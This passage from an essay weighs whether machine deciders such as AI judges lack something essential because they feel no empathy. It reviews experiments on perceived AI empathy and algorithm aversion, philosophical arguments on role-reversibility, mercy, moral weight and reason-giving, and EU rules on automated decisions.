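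*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they carried the human label. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Some participants suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI, and they valued the reply less.

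This is the best evidence that people mind the absence of feeling itself, and value a sentence like "I feel for you" less when nobody feels anything. The words were equally perceptive under both labels, so participants can't have been objecting that the AI had missed something.

However, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. But these readers were judging replies to other people's troubles, and someone in distress may care more about whether a human is answering.

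A message of support also differs from a decision because it is largely meant to let someone know that another person cares. A message from a machine that does not care therefore fails at part of its purpose. A judge's sentence has other purposes, and it may be right even if the judge delivers it coldly.

### People who would rather have the machine

Bigman and Gray asked participants whether a doctor or a computer should decide on a child's surgery. Seven per cent chose the computer when both had the same success rate, but 72 per cent chose it when its success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was 75 per cent. In this study, most people were willing to give up the doctor's compassion for a better chance that the child would recover.

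When participants in a follow-up saw only one of the deciders, its success rate made no detectable difference to their ratings. The computer averaged 2.49 and the doctor 2.94, whether their decisions succeeded 75 or 95 per cent of the time. People apparently notice a machine's greater accuracy when they have to choose between it and a person, but a defendant normally faces only one judge and cannot make that comparison.

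Others may prefer a machine because they distrust human feelings. In 1977, the human rights scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that computers might make law seem more impartial to ordinary people, who suspect judges of prejudice. Lavanchy and colleagues cite later research finding that people expect algorithms to discriminate less than humans. Someone who believes that judges feel less sympathy for defendants like him has a good reason to prefer a judge without feelings, unless the program has learned the same bias from past judgments.

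The people who chose the computer over a person may have liked its calculation, speed or novelty rather than its lack of emotion. Schenk's experiment varied the machine's empathy itself, and even the less socially oriented students accepted the AI more readily, on average, when it had empathy.

### Feeling, attention or competence

The gap between people's ratings of human and machine deciders depends heavily on what they know about the machine. It was about 40 per cent of the length of the scale for parole and about 42 per cent for hiring, where participants learned almost nothing about how well the machine decided. It was 8 to 10 per cent in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which presented both deciders as highly competent. In the surgery cases, it fell from at least 0.72 points to 0.45 when Bigman and Gray stated success rates. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but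 doubts about competence probably explain a good part of the aversion to machine decisions.

Greater openness also increases trust, even though it doesn't give a machine feelings. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people rate ways of using AI to set prison sentences or plan meals. People trusted the process more when they could examine the model's reasoning and when they could find out how its makers had trained and tested it.

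Attention to the individual case seems to matter in both hiring and bail decisions. It is hard to separate from competence, since a judge who overlooks a mother's children is also likely to give her the wrong sentence. A machine could improve at both without any change in what it feels.

Better information may not remove all aversion to machines making decisions. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people whether a doctor, a computer or a doctor advised by the computer should make a medical decision about a child. Sixty-four chose the advised doctor, 32 the doctor alone and four the computer. Many evidently valued the computer's advice but wanted a person to decide. They may have wanted someone who could feel for the child, or someone to hold responsible if the child died, but Bigman and Gray did not ask which.

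Much of this evidence also predates late 2022, when ChatGPT made talking to AI common, and nearly all of it concerns hypothetical decisions. A defendant facing prison might care more about being understood than a survey participant does, or she might care only about the outcome.

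## If a machine judged equally well, would anything be missing?

Suppose a program gave the mother who stole from her employer the same sentence the best human judge would have given, and did equally well for every other defendant. If she cared only about the outcome, she would have no reason to complain. Several philosophers and lawyers think she would still have lost something. Since the program makes no more mistakes than the judge, they have to explain what else a human judge provides. Surprisingly few of them say it is shared feeling.

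### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that machines will eventually stop making the mistakes that people now catch, so they defend human judges on other grounds. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be exposed to judgment, which they call role-reversibility. For example, a judge who sentences a thief could one day stand trial for theft, and the thief could have sat on somebody else's jury.

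Their reason is that citizens of a democracy govern themselves. The judge should be able to tell the mother that citizens have imposed these limits on themselves, and that she happens to be the one held to them today. The mother should be able to see the trial as something citizens like her carry out, even though someone else is judging this time. A program can't take part in this arrangement because nobody can imprison it, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson add in an aside that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

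Taken literally, this argument doesn't require a judge to feel anything, because a judge who had never been afraid could still be sent to prison. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also want judges to think "there but for the grace of god", and a being that didn't mind prison would have little reason to think so. Frank Pasquale, in his 2019 Jotwell review of their article, explicitly links the argument to feeling. He thinks courts owe people a hearing before someone who can experience "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison or the shame of liability for drunk driving. He also argues that nobody can truly punish a robot, since it feels no dismay at losing its liberty. In his view, having robot defendants could make robot judges acceptable only if those defendants were conscious. But Pasquale asks only that a judge be capable of such feelings, not that the judge share the mother's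 dread at the hearing.

Many human judges make decisions that could not be made about them. American immigration judges are citizens, so nobody can deport them, and a judge who sentences a fifteen-year-old will never be fifteen again. Defenders can reply that the judge was once fifteen and could have been born abroad. This reply is convincing about age but less so about birthplace, because a judge born to other parents in another country would arguably be a different person.

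### Could a machine serve the same ends?

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. Human judges may need it to achieve those ends, while AI judges might achieve them in other ways. Similarly, lifeguards need to swim well to reach drowning people, but a drone that drops a lifebelt doesn't.

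The strength of this reply depends on what role-reversibility is for. If it is meant to restrain cruelty, a program has no cruel impulses to restrain, and the legislators who authorise it can still appear before it as defendants. That gives them some reason to make it humane, although few legislators expect to be convicted of theft, and the same is true of judges. If the aim is to make judges take each case seriously, a court could test whether a program uses everything in the file, which is hard to test with a tired judge.

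Self-rule is harder to replace. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility has value in itself, even if it makes no decision more accurate. Citizens could choose a program's rules and all be subject to them, but they would no longer judge cases themselves. This hardly matters when a computer works out a tax bill, but it may matter when a community locks someone up. A juror who has helped to convict a man knows what she has done to him, and may think differently about prison afterwards. A court could ask citizens to attend hearings and confirm a program's sentences, but if they took the task seriously, they would be back to judging the cases themselves.

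Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, also start from freedom and equality but conclude that automation promotes both. They rely on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power over their choices. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. In a free society, Pettit says, people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A defendant who has to hope that the judge likes her can't do that. Sparks and Jayaram argue that a program cannot dominate anyone, because it has no will or moods.

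They attach three conditions: elected representatives or their delegates must introduce the system, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must consider only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. They also value predictability, which current language models often lack, since some give different legal interpretations when the format of a question changes. They admit that their theory may leave something out, because people might need good relationships with those who have power over them as well as protection from bad ones.

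### Mercy

Anyone who shares Pettit's worry about power has reason to be wary of mercy, since a person who needs it is in someone else's power. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, nevertheless consider mercy central to a humane legal system. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate it even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an account of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, says more cautiously that mercy will be "far harder to automate" because, unlike justice, which gives people what they deserve, it is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

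Leniency that no rule can explain is difficult to reconcile with treating like cases alike. Suppose a judge spares a mother prison because her children would go into care. The same reason applies to the next mother in her position, so a program could learn to act on it. Aristotle called this kind of exception equity and regarded it as a form of justice, because it corrects a general law in a case the lawmaker did not foresee. But if the judge would have sent another woman in identical circumstances to prison, no rule can explain the leniency, and the other woman has good reason to call it arbitrary.

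Legal theorists disagree about whether courts should show mercy at all. In *Mercy in Context*, Gray (2024) quotes Jeffrie Murphy's description of mercy as a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality". Dan Markel objects that it breaks a norm of fair dealing with both victim and offender. Its defenders include the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

Even if mercy is valuable, a program that matched the best judges would give lenient sentences to the same people they did. It might still not be merciful, because mercy requires someone who could punish and chooses not to. If a car-park barrier sticks open and a driver leaves without paying, nobody has shown her mercy. The mother goes home to her children whether a judge or a program decides her sentence. She may reasonably value knowing that a person chose to let her go, and be grateful for it, but the lack of that choice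 would not make her sentence unfair.

Mercy also doesn't require shared feeling, at least according to Seneca, one of the philosophers Henderson and Brennan-Marquez draw on. In *On Mercy*, which he addressed to the emperor Nero, Seneca praised mercy as self-restraint in someone with the power to punish. He thought pity was a weakness, and said that a wise man relieves other people's tears without adding his own. Nero was very unlikely ever to stand trial, so Seneca evidently didn't think mercy required reversible roles. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez claim only that such roles make mercy easier, and Nero's later cruelty may support that claim.

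### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that handing life-changing decisions to AI can degrade people even if human experts would agree with every decision. She starts from what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. A judge shows a defendant this respect by bearing the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it as right for this particular person, while aware of what it will do to her life, and taking responsibility for it. Somebody has to bear this weight even when the decision is correct, so Susienka's main concern is not finding someone to blame for mistakes.

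Susienka argues that AI can't bear the weight of a decision because it has no self-consciousness or emotions, lacks a body or has one that differs from ours in morally important ways, and doesn't share the vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. Deciding another person's future, she writes, "ought not leave us cold". Her argument therefore requires the judge to feel something, but not to share the feelings of the person being judged. On her account, a judge who lies awake over the mother's sentence has borne its weight, even without feeling anything like the mother's dread.

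If machines could one day have emotions, part of her argument would fail. But she also objects that a machine would still lack the obligations people have towards one another. This objection is less persuasive for courts than for families or family doctors, because a judge and a defendant are usually strangers before the case. They may at least be fellow citizens, though, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would say is what matters.

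Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, such as people from the same postcode, when a defendant deserves a judgment about her own case. That is a good objection to crude risk scores. But a program that matched the best judges would have to consider the mother's children, her confession and everything else relevant in the file. Human judges also generalise from earlier defendants when they estimate whether someone will reoffend. Susienka says that probability is uninformative about an individual case, but a doctor who knows that an operation saves 90 per cent of patients can tell the next patient something useful.

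van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, is also concerned with recognition, but treats it as a skill of perception. A parent who isn't autistic can gradually learn to see meaning in an autistic child's movements. In the same way, she argues, judges have to keep learning to see defendants as people with rich inner lives, and they often fail when the defendant is disabled, Black or transgender. Her theory requires a perceiver with a living body and needs of its own, but it doesn't require matching feelings. She fears that AI will disrupt this learning, although she allows that technology can also help. Communication devices, for example, have changed how people see autistic people who do not speak. The harm she fears is largely one to the legal system's moral progress, and it is compatible with a fair sentence for the mother.

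Susienka fears a similar loss among the people who stop making decisions. She borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies decay when citizens feel that their contributions don't matter. People who have to apply a law also have to consider whether it is good. Susienka mentions those who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery. A program built in 1850 to match the verdicts of respected judges would have sent many of the escaped people back. Later campaigners could still have changed the law, but the program would not have helped them. This may be her strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on what the judge feels.

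### Giving reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the argument from role-reversibility but still opposes AI judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) describes a monster that uses only patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, the judgment a human judge would write. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The only true explanation is that certain patterns of words tend to follow others, which gives Tom no reason to pay. Tom could also reasonably walk out if a human judge could say only that he had ruled against Tom because he had missed lunch.

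Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a legal decision must rest on a rationale, meaning reasons that at least aim to justify it. The monster may print a judgment full of good reasons, but it did not decide for those reasons. He thinks the same is true of every AI judge, because all AI works by correlation and can only "decide" a case by predicting what people would consider correct. He says the argument would hold even if machines were conscious. The argument therefore doesn't depend on shared feeling, and it would exclude even a machine that felt the mother's dread but reached its verdict by correlation.

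The claim about all AI is doubtful, because developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass a test, such as a computer program that works, whether or not a person would have written it. A model trained this way is not simply predicting human opinion, though this doesn't prove that it acts on reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also accepts that reasoning can arise from brain processes that aren't themselves reasons, but he denies that it could arise from statistical processes. He relies on what he calls a widespread consensus that thought, unlike computation, can't be reduced to the physical processes beneath it. Functionalists would dispute that thought and computation differ in this way.

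Human judges do not always decide for the reasons they give either. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character strongly influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human decisions also lack a real rationale, that discredits courts without making AI judges any better. He finds juries more troubling because they deliberate in secret and give no reasons. He suggests that each juror may have reasons for her own vote, but he isn't sure this solves the problem and may have to limit his argument to trials without juries. That would be a large exception, and it would make his argument harder to combine with role-reversibility, since Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury.

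Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), also think reasons are central, but they focus on the standing of judges. Susienka fears that AI will degrade human dignity. Tamez and Symons answer that neither technology nor other people can reduce the dignity people have simply as human beings, though others can fail to respect it. Social dignity, which comes with a role and other people's recognition, can rise and fall. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of Cynthia, an appeal judge, without knowing who she is. He insults her but doesn't damage her dignity as a judge.

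That dignity depends partly on judges weighing the evidence and explaining their decisions. Tamez and Symons argue that if Cynthia began passing on conclusions she couldn't explain, she would lose standing and the public would lose confidence in the court. They also worry that judges who rely on AI will think less critically. They recommend systems that help judges give reasons, and training in how to use them.

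None of this requires Cynthia to share anyone's feelings. It also gives the mother little to complain about, because she has no right to a judge with high social standing, and Tamez and Symons themselves accept that it might be a good thing for some roles to lose dignity. She needs an explanation that she can challenge on appeal. A program that provided one would meet that need, unless Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that its explanation could never be the real basis of its decision.

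### The detached judge

A human judge might have sentenced so many thieves that she no longer feels anything about it. She could still read the whole file, give the mother the right sentence and explain it clearly.

| What a machine would supposedly lack | Does it require feeling? | Does the detached judge have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the same kind of judgment | Only if punishment has to hurt | Yes |
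| The ability to show mercy | Not on Seneca's view | Yes, though she may rarely use it |
| Bearing the moral weight | Yes, about the decision | No |
| Deciding on the basis of reasons | No | Yes |
| Standing as someone who gives reasons | No | Yes |

Susienka would probably accept that this judge fails her test, since she says we might have good reason to worry about someone who felt nothing when making such a decision. She could add that the judge, unlike a program, can bear the weight of the decision and deserves criticism for not doing so. That difference is real, but it supports a complaint about the judge's attitude. An appeal court would not overturn a correct and well-explained sentence because the judge felt nothing.

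If the detached judge's sentence is fair, a decision can be fair even if the decider feels nothing. The argument against machine deciders then fails at premise 2 or premise 3, depending on which one its defenders use to introduce the requirement of feeling. They could insist that her sentence is unfair, but they would then also have to call many correct decisions in busy courts unfair.

### A right to a human decision

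Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas as an advocate of such a right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), Tasioulas argues that the procedures people use matter as well as the results. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), however, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers arguments based on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, individual treatment, and harm to third parties, and finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He usually prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

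European law contains a limited version of the right. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people need not accept a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This does not apply if a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. A separate directive sets similar limits for criminal justice authorities.

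Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automatically generated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm the outcome.

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. The Act requires that people be able to oversee such a system, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Its preamble adds that a human must still make the final decision. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules for courts until 2 December 2027.

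These laws require a human to be involved, but they don't require that person to have empathy. Pope Leo XIV took a similar position on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026), he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. A detached human judge could provide that oversight and take that responsibility.

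However, oversight is weaker than a human decision, and Susienka doubts that it would be enough. She quotes a 2019 report for the Council of Europe by Karen Yeung, who warned that people supervising automated systems may be reluctant to intervene and can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. A judge who approves sixty recommended sentences in a morning probably hasn't decided any of them herself.

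A court could avoid this by having a judge consider each case afresh, but as Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out, the program would then be redundant. He also rejects limiting fresh reviews to appeals, because everyone who lost would appeal on the ground that the program had no rationale. That seems likely when people face prison, but less likely for parking fines, which many drivers would rather pay than spend a morning in court.

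Defendants might also want to give up the right to a human judge. Susienka would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, and she recognises that those who have suffered from biased courts might prefer one. Allowing this choice fits her argument about respect for the defendant better than role-reversibility, because the mother can waive her own claim to a human judge's attention but not her fellow citizens' interest in carrying out the law themselves. Her choice also has to be a real one. If she would wait eight months in jail for a human judge and one day for the program, she might choose the program just to get home to her children. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that such backlogs come from underfunding the courts, which is a political choice.
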